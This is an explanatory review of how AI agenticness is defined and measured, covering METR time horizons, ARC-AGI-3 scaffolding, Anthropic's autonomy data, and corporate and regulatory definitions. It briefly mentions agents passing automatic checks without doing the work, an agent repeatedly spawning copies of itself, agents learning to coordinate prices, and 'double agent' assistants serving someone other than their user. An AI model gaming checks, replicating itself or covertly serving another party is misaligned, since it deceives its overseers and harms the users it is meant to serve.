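METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the time horizon in March 2025. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in human working time, at which an agent is expected to succeed with a given reliability. An agent with a 50 per cent time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a human expert two hours. The agent usually finishes such tasks several times faster than a person.

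METR uses more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained and has a result that a program can check. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to finish as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people finish in one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours. An agent then attempts each task six times. METR also looks for runs in which the agent passed the automatic check without doing the work.

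The last step is to fit a logistic curve, which falls from nearly 1 for very short tasks to nearly 0 for very long ones. One can write such a curve as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50 per cent time horizon and b determines how steeply the curve falls. Fitting it means finding the values of h and b that best match the agent's record of successes and failures. If h is four hours and b is 1, the agent has an 80 per cent chance at a one-hour task and a 20 per cent chance at a sixteen-hour task. If h is four hours and b is 2, it has an 80 per cent chance at a two-hour task. The two agents have the same 50 per cent horizon, but the second can be trusted with tasks twice as long by anyone who wants four successes in five. METR therefore publishes an 80 per cent horizon as well.

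GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50 per cent horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists figures from early 2026 of about 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, 5.9 hours for GPT-5.2 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview then reached at least 16 hours. When METR added that model in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

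The tasks are too short to measure the newest models. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. METR (2026) enlarged the set in January, but the latest models fail relatively few tasks even in the larger set. Without enough failures, a fitted curve can't show the task length at which an agent starts to fail half the time. Companies have released stronger models since May, and the test may not distinguish between them.

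The time horizon fits the 2023 definition's idea of goal complexity fairly well, because both use humans as the standard. But tasks that take the same time can differ in difficulty. METR averages the times of successful attempts only, so a puzzle that two experts out of ten solve in an hour counts as a one-hour task, and so does an hour of routine work that all ten complete. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than as one long task, because many people could share them out. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system in which every repair exposes another fault.

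The method also needs people who can finish the task or estimate how long it would take. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) mentions a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. Mathematicians had tried and failed to prove it for more than 150 years, so there was no human completion time to put on METR's scale.

The 2023 definition includes the range of goals a system can achieve in goal complexity, and a single time horizon is of little help in measuring that range. METR has found similar growth in horizons outside software, but from different starting levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A company therefore can't infer from a coding agent's twelve-hour horizon that the agent could do twelve hours of an accountant's work.

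A horizon also combines the difficulty of goals with reliability. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If a new version always succeeded at the tasks with mixed results, its horizon would rise, even if it still failed every task that the old version had always failed. Nobody helps the agent during METR's tests, so the horizon also partly measures independent execution.

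This mixing is a defect in a measure of goal complexity alone, but it is closer to an advantage in a measure of agenticness, because the definition requires all its components together.

### Adaptability and ARC-AGI-3

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs competitions and tests of machine reasoning, launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games. A player sees a coloured grid and can try some actions, but gets no instructions or stated goal. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes ARC-AGI-3 as a test of whether agents can "adapt on the fly" to new interactive environments, which is very close to adaptability in the 2023 definition.

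The score depends on whether a system finishes and how many actions it needs. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that about 500 members of the public played the games first. For each level, the human baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. A system that eventually wins by trying everything therefore scores badly. People can solve every game, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the public games.

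When ARC-AGI-3 launched, frontier models scored under 1 per cent. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that in November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first to score 100 per cent. It used a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, and Faisal gives its score on the standard setup as 70.3 per cent. Other models show the same kind of gap between setups.

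| Model | Standard setup | Other setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public games) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | 99.95% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

OpenAI found the reason for the gap in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol did much worse than the company expected. The standard scaffold deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a list of its moves and some brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold also deleted the oldest messages. As in its own products, OpenAI then kept the reasoning and summarized old messages instead of deleting them. The score nearly tripled, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

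The results for GPT-6 Astra support the same conclusion. Its score ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent on the standard setup, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed, but stayed between 96.7 and 99.9 per cent on the adapted setup. More reasoning seems to help most when the model has to keep reconstructing information it previously had.

Each score in the table therefore measures a model and its scaffold together. Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard setup, but Claude Opus 5, an older and weaker model, easily beats that score in a scaffold built by Strands Agents, which publishes software for making agents. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an open model that reached 75.56 on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 competition while running offline on a single graphics processor. Its weights were not trained on the test games. The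 agents tried short batches of actions and kept files of confirmed rules, excluded rules and reusable scripts. Much of what the test counts as adaptation consisted of updating those files. Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices, none decisive by itself.

ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score because they measure different things. The standard setup compares models under equal conditions, and ARC Prize thinks a future AI with fully general abilities should succeed on it. The adapted setup tests a model with the memory its maker designed for it. For the 2023 definition, the adapted score is usually the better guide, since people trust a complete system with their credit card, not a model alone. A company that buys a model and writes its own scaffold can't assume it will get either score.

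ARC-AGI-3 tests more than adaptability, because a player also has to discover the goal, whereas people give goals to the systems Shavit and colleagues wrote about. Its test of adaptability is limited, though. ARC Prize points out that the games are closed-ended and deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Some games become harder in unfamiliar ways. In one maze game, GPT-6 Astra first wrote a program to find its way, then added rules for fighting guards, and later had to predict the movements of patrols. But a player knows from the start that the game is new. A purchasing assistant that has ordered from the same supplier for a year has to notice that something has changed before it can adapt, and these games don't test whether it would.

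### Independent execution and how often people step in

Independent execution is harder to measure because the 2023 definition is better read as referring to how much supervision an agent needs, while most of the data concern how people supervise agents in practice. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions, some with Claude Code and others with agents that customers built on Anthropic's models.

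One of Anthropic's measures is the length of a Claude Code turn, which is how long it works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. Half of turns last less than about 45 seconds. The longest turns are more informative. In early October 2025, only one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 25 minutes. By January 2026 that threshold had risen to over 45 minutes, and it then fell somewhat. It rose steadily, without jumping when Anthropic released new models. Anthropic infers that its models could already handle more independence than people were giving them.

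That is a plausible reading, though the product was also improving and users may have been attempting bigger jobs. Duration is a poor measure anyway, because a faster model that does the same work unaided will have shorter turns. Comparing the 45 minutes with the time horizon of nearly five hours that METR found for Claude Opus 4.5 doesn't help either, as Anthropic warns, because the 45 minutes are elapsed time and the five hours are how long the work would take a human.

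Approvals and interruptions vary with the user's experience. People who have used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those with 750 sessions do so in over 40 per cent. Yet experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for beginners. An evaluator would therefore conclude that the agent needs less help when an experienced person uses it if they counted approvals, but more if they counted interruptions.

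The data on difficult tasks conflict in a similar way. Among customers' agents, people had some involvement in 87 per cent of tool calls on the simplest tasks, like editing one line of code, but only 67 per cent on highly complex ones, like writing a compiler. If involvement measured need, agents would need less help to write a compiler than to edit a single line. Within Claude Code, however, people interrupt more often on harder tasks, and Claude stops to ask questions more than twice as often on the hardest tasks as on the easiest. Part of the explanation is that Anthropic counts the share of tool calls that involve a person. Someone who approves a one-line edit might be involved in every call, while someone supervising a compiler could answer ten important questions during a thousand calls.

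The reasons for stopping are more informative than the totals. In 32 per cent of a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the user supplied missing technical context or corrected Claude, which is evidence that it needed help. But in 7 per cent the user wanted to take the next step personally, and in 5 per cent the user had changed the requirements. In 12 per cent of the cases where Claude stopped on its own, it was asking for a password or some other kind of access, which most employees would also have to request.

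Anthropic's best evidence that the need for supervision has fallen comes from its own staff. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. Results would probably not have improved if people had merely stopped paying attention. However, the staff may have become better at giving instructions, and Claude judged which tasks had succeeded. Anthropic concludes that the autonomy of agents in use is "co-constructed by the model, the user, and the product".

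Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds that AI is automating some parts of AI research and development, but that humans remain involved and the process as a whole has not sped up significantly. The share of work an AI produces is therefore a poor guide to its independence, because an agent can write nearly all of a program and still depend on a person to tell it what is worth writing. Human involvement doesn't show how much the agent needs people either, since some of the work might have turned out just as well without them.

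Testing agents without any human help avoids this problem. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed on their own 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. To find out how much help the other 54 per cent needed, OpenAI would have to repeat them with increasing amounts of assistance, as Feng and colleagues propose in their assisted evaluation. That would be expensive, but it would measure how much help an agent needs regardless of how anxious its users are.

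### Environmental complexity

No measure of environmental complexity is as widely accepted as the time horizon. Legg and Hutter's formula includes one, but nobody can compute it exactly. One could instead count features that Shavit and colleagues mention, such as domains, stakeholders and external tools. Each is easy enough to count, but it is not obvious whether a setting with two stakeholders and thirty tools is more complex than one with ten stakeholders and no tools.

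The other measures mostly use simple environments. METR describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than real work, which tends to involve other people and standards of success that no program can check. The agents it tested did worse on the messier tasks in its original study. In later work, agents performed substantially worse when METR judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. Code can pass every test and still be unacceptable to the people who maintain the program.

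These findings suggest that the component could be measured indirectly by keeping the goal the same and changing the surroundings. An evaluator could ask a coding agent to fix one bug in a tidy program with good tests, then in a copy without tests, and then in a copy where two teams disagree about what the program should do. The drop in the agent's success rate from one version to the next would show how well it handles each kind of complexity. This method would give several numbers instead of one, and the evaluator would still have to decide which complications matter.

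Data from actual use can't easily fill the gap. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls that Anthropic sampled from its customers' agents, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. Software is unusually easy to check, since one can run a program to see whether it works. The figures are much weaker evidence of how agents perform in law or medicine, where checking an answer may take as much expertise as producing it.

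### Whether the components rise together

If the components always rose and fell together, how they are weighted would hardly matter, because any weighting would rank systems in the same order. Over several years, they do seem to rise together. Time horizons grew from about two hours in August 2025 to at least sixteen in May 2026, although METR changed its tasks in between. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1 per cent to over 80 per cent in about eight months, even on the standard setup. Anthropic's staff intervened less often as Claude Code became more successful. A better model tends to improve all three measures at once.

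The time a task takes clearly isn't all that makes it hard for agents. The agents that finished 46 per cent of OpenAI's research tasks also handled 79 per cent of checks on training runs, but Udinmwen reports that they failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of a trained model.

The gap is wider in open-ended research. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a machine-learning technique as good as one in a recent paper that the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15 per cent of that paper's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. At the time, in October, GPT-6 Astra was already learning unfamiliar games in fewer actions than the typical person. A player can find and confirm a game's hidden rule within minutes, but research may have no such rule, and a researcher may not know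 for weeks whether an idea was any good.

In ordinary use, too, an AI's independence does not always rise with the complexity of its task. Anthropic had Claude rate customers' tool calls for autonomy on a scale from 1 to 10, and some of the highest averages were for routine jobs, such as checking that a computer system was still running (8.0) and sending meeting reminders (7.6). Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 3.2. For the extraordinarily complex goal of proving the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematician worked with Claude on a proof rather than leaving Claude to work alone.

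However, some apparent gaps between components come from how the systems are tested. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had an official score of 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, although it had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics. Much of this apparent gap between reasoning and adaptability came from a scaffold that kept discarding the model's reasoning. To find out how large the gaps between components really are, someone would have to run the same systems on a test of every component, keeping each system's scaffold the same throughout.

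A single rough number, such as the time horizon, is good enough for following the field from year to year, but not for an insurer comparing two agents in the same month, because one may be better at long coding tasks and the other at coping when a supplier changes its website.

Shavit and colleagues wrote in 2023 that GPT-4 could complete only a limited range of real-world tasks. Agents can now complete a far wider, though still limited, range, including software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. In 2023 the main question about an agent was whether it could finish a task of any length at all. In late 2026 it is more often whether the agent can do so when the goal is vague, when nobody can check the result automatically, or when the people involved want different things. Existing measures cover these conditions least.

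## How researchers and companies have quoted and altered the definition

Shavit and colleagues hoped to inform regulators, courts and insurers. Factory engineers, consultants and a lawyer campaigning for trustworthy digital assistants have also used their definition, and most of them changed it.

The definition had more than one version from the start. The white paper's abstract, which Shavit and colleagues also put on OpenAI's website, does not mention degree, adaptability or environments, and many people read only the abstract. When Shavit presented the paper, he said "limited direct human supervision". With "human" added, an agent whose every command passes through an automatic monitor could still count as highly agentic, because no human supervises it directly.

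### Changes in engineering papers

*AI Agents and Agentic AI* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a review for manufacturers, repeats the definition almost word for word but replaces "complex" environments with "dynamic" ones. The words differ in meaning, since a tax code is complex but may stay the same for months, and a conveyor belt that keeps changing speed is dynamic but simple. The change suits factories, where demand and supplies fluctuate, and does little harm because the review also lists all four components, including environmental complexity.

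Ren and colleagues also report that OpenAI treats being agentic as a spectrum. But they write that AI agents "naturally transition into Agentic AI systems" when their capabilities reach a high enough threshold, which they don't specify. They use the two terms for successive stages of technology. Shavit and colleagues did reserve "agentic AI systems" for a high degree of agenticness, but they used "agents" as a looser name for the same systems.

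Vatankhah Barenji and Khoshgoftar (2025), in *Agentic AI for Autonomous Anomaly Management in Complex Systems*, depart further from the original. They cite the white paper for the idea that agenticness measures how autonomously a system works and how far it maintains "sustained, context-sensitive behaviour". This wording omits goals and success. By this measure, a thermostat would rate fairly high, because it runs alone for years and responds to room temperature. Their next sentence lists the four components in the white paper's order but cites a work from 2021, two years before the white paper.

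Vatankhah Barenji and Khoshgoftar also cite the white paper in a sentence that describes language models such as GPT and BERT as able to plan, reason and act intelligently in changing contexts. Shavit and colleagues were much more cautious, even about GPT-4. A table in Vatankhah Barenji and Khoshgoftar's paper contrasts "AI agents", which have low adaptability and use no tools, with "agentic AI", which has high adaptability and does use them. This turns a matter of degree into two categories, and it conflicts with their own description of AI agents as carrying out plans by calling other software.

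Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin's *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (2025) changes the definition in ways that affect its argument. Flehmig and colleagues want to warn human operators when an agentic system, such as one that watches for leaks during hydrogen refuelling, may be about to fail. They list goal complexity, environmental complexity, adaptability and "autonomy", which replaces independent execution.

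Independent execution covers only what a system achieves reliably. Flehmig and colleagues describe autonomy as carrying out tasks and making decisions with minimal or no human intervention, and they conclude that autonomy may not directly affect reliability. That conclusion could not apply to independent execution, because an unreliable system has little independent execution by definition.

The meaning of environmental complexity changes in a similar way. In the white paper, it concerns the environments in which a system can achieve its goal, whereas for Flehmig and colleagues it concerns those in which people deploy the system. A hospital delivery robot that keeps getting stuck in crowded corridors would have high environmental complexity in their sense but low environmental complexity in the original sense.

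Their versions suit their purpose better. They argue that agentic systems fail mainly because of unpredictable surroundings and a limited ability to adapt. One can't ask whether a property harms reliability if reliability is part of the property. But combining their ratings with ratings based on the white paper would mix different quantities.

Flehmig and colleagues also state that ChatGPT alone would not count as agentic, but they include it on a chart that shows how a system's agenticness could vary along the four characteristics. They seem to use the definition both as a scale and as a test that a system can fail. Shavit and colleagues, by contrast, found no clear line between agents and systems like GPT-4.

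### Whitt's agenticity and agentiality

Richard Whitt, a lawyer who had spent eleven years at Google, made the most substantial addition two months after the white paper. In *Promoting Two Dimensions of AI Agency* (2024), he quoted OpenAI's definition but called the property "agenticity" and used it to measure capability. He added "agentiality" to measure the relationship between a system and its user, meaning the degree to which the system is "actually authorized to ably represent" that user. Signs of agentiality include the user's informed consent, a contract, a signature, and permission tied to a digital identity.

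Suppose two grocery-shopping assistants run on the same model and scaffold, have the same capabilities and need the same amount of supervision. They are equally agentic under the 2023 definition. But one belongs to a supermarket chain, which has told it to favour the chain's own brands, while the other is contractually required to put the shopper first. Only the second clearly represents the shopper. Whitt borrows the security writer Bruce Schneier's term "double agents" for assistants that appear to work for their users while serving someone else.

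Whitt (2025), in *Rise of the KnowMeBots*, observes that the white paper does not directly address what makes an AI system validly authorised to act for a person. Shavit and colleagues touch on the subject when they discuss a user's decision to let an assistant spend money, but their definition does not include authorisation. Whitt wants authorisation to grow with capability, so that an assistant may take more consequential actions only if it has a closer and more accountable relationship with its user. He suggests that the companies providing such assistants accept duties of care and loyalty like those of doctors and lawyers.

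Agentiality combines several properties, and an assistant can have one without another. For example, a shopper who clicks "I agree" on terms that allow her assistant to take commissions has authorised an assistant that isn't loyal to her. The word "ably" also makes capability part of agentiality, though capability was supposed to be the other dimension. Still, the basic distinction is sound, because a company could transfer a purchasing assistant from one customer to another without changing anything it can do. *The word agent is ambiguous*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes much the same distinction with two questions, "who do they work for?" and "are they agentic?"

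Reisman and Whitt (2024), in *New Perspectives on AI Agentiality and Democracy*, rightly argue that capability alone is "agnostic as to whom it serves". They go too far in adding that once people focus on whom an agent serves, questions of bias, surveillance and safety become "commentary". The assistant that mistakenly bought a ticket to Japan might have been entirely loyal to its user, so loyalty doesn't guarantee safety.

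Bent objects that this vocabulary has entered policy writing before researchers have agreed on what an agent is, and warns that policies may be based on obsolete or incomplete definitions. The worry is reasonable, but Bent cites only one policy text, the article by Reisman and Whitt. Whitt is reusing his own terms there, so the article isn't evidence that policymakers have adopted them. Bent has also added to the confusion by claiming to "introduce the term agenticness" in a paper that cites Shavit and colleagues, and by giving the word different dimensions.

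### Researchers who chose other criteria

*The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) describes the first edition of a public database of the same name, which covers 67 agentic systems from 2024. Casper and colleagues were interested in effects on society, and they loosely followed Chan and colleagues' four characteristics, which include directness of impact, rather than the 2023 definition. For long-term planning, Chan and colleagues had asked whether makers designed or trained a system to plan, while Casper and colleagues ask whether it can make plans and carry them out. A system that learned to plan without anyone intending it can therefore qualify.

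For the next edition, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, replaced this list with four requirements based on Chan and colleagues, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, and Feng and colleagues. A system must meet all of them:

- **Autonomy.** It can do most tasks independently, though it may need its principal's input on critical decisions.
- **Goal complexity.** It can reliably make at least three tool calls on its own, working from a high-level request without step-by-step instructions.
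- **Environmental interaction.** It can choose its tools and has write access to a computer, so that it can change things as well as read them.
- **Generality.** It can handle vague instructions and adapt to new tasks.

These requirements are much easier to apply than the 2023 definition. For example, the agent that found and summarised a 1990s paper passes the test for goal complexity because it made five tool calls. But three calls are weak evidence of a complex goal, since an agent might need that many to compare the weather in three cities. Environmental interaction also differs from environmental complexity, since a program that can delete files has write access even if its environment is simple.

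The autonomy requirement is also less precise than it looks. Staufer and colleagues take its wording from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel and equate the requirement with level 2 on Feng and colleagues' scale, where the user and the agent share the planning and the work. A system that does most tasks alone and asks about critical decisions seems closer to level 3, where the agent leads and consults the user. Setting the requirement at level 2 includes systems whose users still do much of the work.

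Staufer and colleagues relied on public information, such as documentation and demonstrations, and did not test the agents experimentally. That is understandable for a survey that began with 95 candidates, but it means they could only establish whether there was public evidence that a system achieves complex goals. They also required every system to be publicly available and either popular or made by a prominent company, so the 30 systems they chose aren't a complete list of agents. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page adds that agents for businesses are at levels 1 to 2 while being designed and levels 3 to 5 once in use.

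The attributes in these lists are also common elsewhere. *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, Mubarak Raji and Masooda Bashir's 2026 review of 21 scholarly works, records which attributes of agentic AI each work discusses.

| Attribute | Works out of 21 |
|---|---|
| Goal complexity | 16 |
| Autonomy | 15 |
| Adaptability | 14 |
| Interaction with the environment | 14 |
| Learning | 13 |
| Making workflows more efficient | 9 |
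| Working with other agents | 9 |
| Temporal coherence | 1 |

Goals and autonomy are the most common attributes, followed closely by adaptability. Learning is nearly as common, although the 2023 definition doesn't require it. The totals are approximate because Raji and Bashir sometimes inferred an attribute from a work as a whole. For instance, they don't list autonomy for Chan and colleagues, but another reader might have inferred it from directness of impact. They also included only peer-reviewed works, which excludes the white paper itself.

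### What businesses mean by "agentic"

Benthall and Clark (2025), in *Validity Is What You Need*, quote the 2023 definition exactly, call it useful and stress that its components are matters of degree. They treat it as the research sense of "agentic AI" and argue that businesses use the term for a way of delivering software, comparable to software that customers rent over the internet. The product sold as agentic AI takes several connected steps within a company's ordinary work, such as processing insurance claims.

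Benthall and Clark illustrate the difference with a robot that explores the deep sea and collects unknown forms of life. It navigates by itself and adapts to a complex environment, so it would have a great deal of agenticness, but they think it would not be agentic AI in the business sense. Conversely, many products called "multi-agent systems" merely divide a job among several calls to a language model, much as programmers have long divided programs into subroutines. They call this use of "agency" watered down.

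Benthall and Clark's business definition describes a market better than it describes a property of machines. The literature-search agent is agentic AI in this sense when a law firm builds it into its daily work, but not when a student uses it at home. They argue that the firm cares about whether the whole application does its particular job. If each step is 90 per cent accurate, four steps in a row succeed only about 66 per cent of the time. They expect that firms with good tests will often be able to replace the language model with something simpler and cheaper. The product would still be agentic AI in the business sense, even if it could no longer cope with anything unexpected.

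The consultancy EY stays closer to the 2023 definition but ranks its components. EY's *Unlocking the potential of agentic AI* lists goal complexity and independent execution as primary capabilities, and a system needs both to count as agentic. Adaptability and environmental complexity are secondary, along with generality and impact. These help determine how agentic a system is, but a system can have very little of them and still qualify.

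This ranking gives managers a simple first question, but it has a considerable drawback. An agent that negotiates complicated supply contracts unaided but stops working whenever a supplier changes a form could pass EY's two main tests, even though it is a poor choice for unattended work. In its version for general readers, EY says that a system highly developed on all six dimensions is more agentic "and therefore more impactful". This is partly true by definition, because impact is one of the six.

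Some companies call ordinary software agentic. Casper and colleagues excluded several products from the first AI Agent Index because they had no meaningfully greater agency than ChatGPT-4o, a chatbot that could hold a conversation, follow custom instructions and search the web. They name Taskade, Vonage AI Virtual Assistant, Talkdesk, IBM WatsonX and ActionAgents. They also mention many "agentic" customer service systems that did not meet their criteria.

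These examples show that a product can be less agentic than its label suggests, but not how often this happens. Casper and colleagues used Chan and colleagues' list to judge the products as they were in 2024, and some have probably changed since. The examples also don't show what the sellers intended. A seller who added web search to a chatbot could truthfully call it "more agentic" than last year's version, because web search slightly increases its agenticness.

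### Which parts survive

The table compares the original definition with several shorter or reworded versions. These examples can't show how common each change is.

| Version | Degree | Adaptability | Environments | What the system does | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 definition | Yes | Yes | Complex | Achieves complex goals | Limited and direct |
| White paper's abstract | No | No | No | Pursues complex goals | Limited and direct |
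| Ren and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Dynamic | Achieves complex goals | Limited and direct |
| Vatankhah Barenji and Khoshgoftar | Yes | Partly | No | Operates | Autonomous |
| Flehmig and colleagues | No | Yes | No | Pursues complex goals | Limited and direct |
| Bent's paraphrase | Yes | Yes | Complex | Achieves complex goals | Minimal |
| Benthall and Clark's summary | No | Yes | Complex | Achieves complex goals | Limited |
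| EY's primary capabilities | Yes, above a threshold | Secondary | Secondary | Achieves complex goals | Limited |

Researchers and companies that restate the definition almost always keep complex goals and limited supervision. They keep adaptability more often than one might expect from the abstract, especially when they list the components instead of condensing them into a sentence. They are more likely to drop the reference to environments.

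Replacing "limited" with "minimal" makes the definition stricter. An agent that works all day and asks its user two questions has limited supervision, but it is debatable whether that supervision is minimal. Dropping "direct" can have more serious consequences. Without that word, a manager who reads a list of an agent's overnight orders every morning counts as supervising it, so the agent seems less agentic and her company may take fewer precautions.

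Writers often drop the idea of degree after quoting the definition accurately, which makes the change harder to spot. Benthall and Clark quote the whole definition, then summarise it in a table as a description of what agentic AI is, without mentioning degree. Ren and colleagues keep the word "degree" but soon add a threshold. This hardly matters to an engineer who only needs to say what kind of system a paper is about, but it matters much more to a customer. If "agentic" is a category, a seller may use the word for a chatbot that can run one web search, and the customer has no reason to ask how much the chatbot can do alone.

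## How governments and regulators define AI agents and agentic AI

Several public bodies also treat "agentic AI" as a category, but they define it differently from sellers. They use "AI agent" for a single system and "agentic AI" for a group of agents working together. The fullest official account is *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, a working paper published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) in February 2026. It compares existing definitions and matches their features with the OECD's own definition of an AI system.

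### One agent or several

The OECD summarises the terms "AI agent" and "agentic AI" in *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*. An AI agent perceives its environment and acts on it "with a degree of autonomy", using tools as needed to achieve specific goals and adapting to changing inputs and contexts. Agentic AI "generally refers to systems composed of multiple co-ordinated AI agents". These systems divide tasks, pursue complex objectives over long periods, work in more open-ended and less predictable environments, and need minimal human supervision.

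The OECD's definitions include nearly everything in Shavit and colleagues' 2023 definition, but divide it between two terms. Complex goals, complex environments and little supervision are in the definition of agentic AI, while adaptation is in the definition of an AI agent. Unlike Shavit and colleagues, the OECD also requires agentic AI to have more than one agent. Agentic AI only has to "pursue" its objectives under the OECD's definition, so a group of agents that achieved none of them could still qualify.

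PPC Land, a news site about digital marketing, reports that the working paper reviewed 18 sources. All 18 mention objectives and outputs, and most mention autonomy. Many, but not all, mention adaptiveness and influence on the environment, and only four mention data or input. Goals and autonomy also ranked first in Raji and Bashir's count of scholarly works. But the OECD looked for elements of its own definition of an AI system, which include neither the complexity of a goal nor the number of agents. Its counts therefore can't show how many sources would reserve "agentic AI" for several agents.

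The working paper also separates autonomy from agency. In PPC Land's account, autonomy is the capacity to act without direct human involvement, while agency involves forming goals independently, reasoning over the long term and adapting strategy. This distinction is awkward because a system can count as agentic AI while pursuing only the objectives people gave it, yet it would then lack agency in the OECD's sense, unless splitting an objective into subtasks counts as forming goals. Shavit and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving self-chosen goals out of their definition of agenticness.

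Officials who divide the terms this way often cite Sapkota, Roumeliotis and Karkee (2025), whose review *AI Agents vs. Agentic AI* describes agentic AI as a "paradigm shift" marked by collaboration between agents, dynamic division of tasks, persistent memory and coordinated autonomy. The review lists customer support, scheduling and data summaries as work for AI agents, and research automation, robot coordination and support for medical decisions as work for agentic AI. Automating research is harder than scheduling meetings however many agents do it, so these examples don't show that the number of agents is what matters.

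The idea that agentic AI consists of multiple agents may have more than one origin. *AI Insights*, a series of British government guidance, defines agentic AI as "AI systems composed of agents that can behave and interact autonomously". The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, used the same words in the glossary of its June 2025 strategy, a month after Sapkota and colleagues published their review. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, also distinguishes agentic AI by its use of multiple agents, saying it "goes further by coordinating multiple agents" (quoted in *Agentic AI*, Darous's 2026 article for the French data protection authority).

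A problem with this definition is that it excludes a single agent even if it has every other property on the OECD's list. Suppose a coding agent spends twelve hours repairing a large, badly documented program, changes its approach several times and asks nobody for help. It has a high degree of agenticness under the 2023 definition. On the OECD's usual reading, it is an AI agent but not agentic AI, because it worked without other agents. Osmond and Jego, who think agency begins with a loop and tools, would also not require a second model.

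The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a group of four British regulators, describes a real example of the reverse case in *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026). The insurer Allianz processes claims for spoiled food with seven specialised agents, which retrieve evidence from several sources and collaborate on each claim. This system is agentic AI under the reading that requires several agents. If Allianz replaced them with one agent that had the same tools and handled the same claims equally well, the system would be only an AI agent under that reading, though neither customers nor claims staff would notice a difference.

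It can also be hard to count agents. A developer might give one language model seven sets of instructions and call the result seven agents, or put all the instructions into a single prompt and call it one. Shavit's example of an agent that kept starting copies of itself would have met the requirement for several agents, even though it achieved nothing.

Regulators have good reasons to care how many agents a system has. The DRCF warns that harmful behaviour can arise in a network even if each agent in it seems benign, and that agents may learn to coordinate prices without being told to. Errors can also spread from one agent to the next, which makes it harder to establish who was responsible. A competition authority that examined each agent separately could miss these problems. They are reasons to record the number of agents, for which engineers already have the term "multi-agent system", but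 not to treat that number as a sign of how hard the goal is or how little supervision the system needs.

### Official definitions that allow a single agent

The ICO has since moved away from its 2025 glossary. Its January 2026 report on agentic AI says that developers create what the industry calls agentic AI by connecting a language model or other foundation model to tools such as databases, memory and operating systems. The report uses a separate term, "multi-agent system", for several agents together. Two months later, the ICO and three other regulators published the DRCF paper, which defines agentic AI as "systems of AI agents", though a footnote says the paper doesn't aim to agree a common definition. A company with a single shopping agent could reasonably conclude that the agent is agentic AI under the ICO report but only a component of agentic AI under the DRCF paper.

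The ICO's 2026 account is close to the 2023 definition in substance. It covers systems that have limits but can pursue goals autonomously, adapt to new situations and show some capacity resembling reasoning. The ICO also notes that how agentic a model is can vary significantly with the tools around it. For measuring agents, however, it lists Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four dimensions (autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality) and adds underspecification in Chan and colleagues' sense. It excludes chatbots without external tools, and notes that companies sell some of these as "AI agents".

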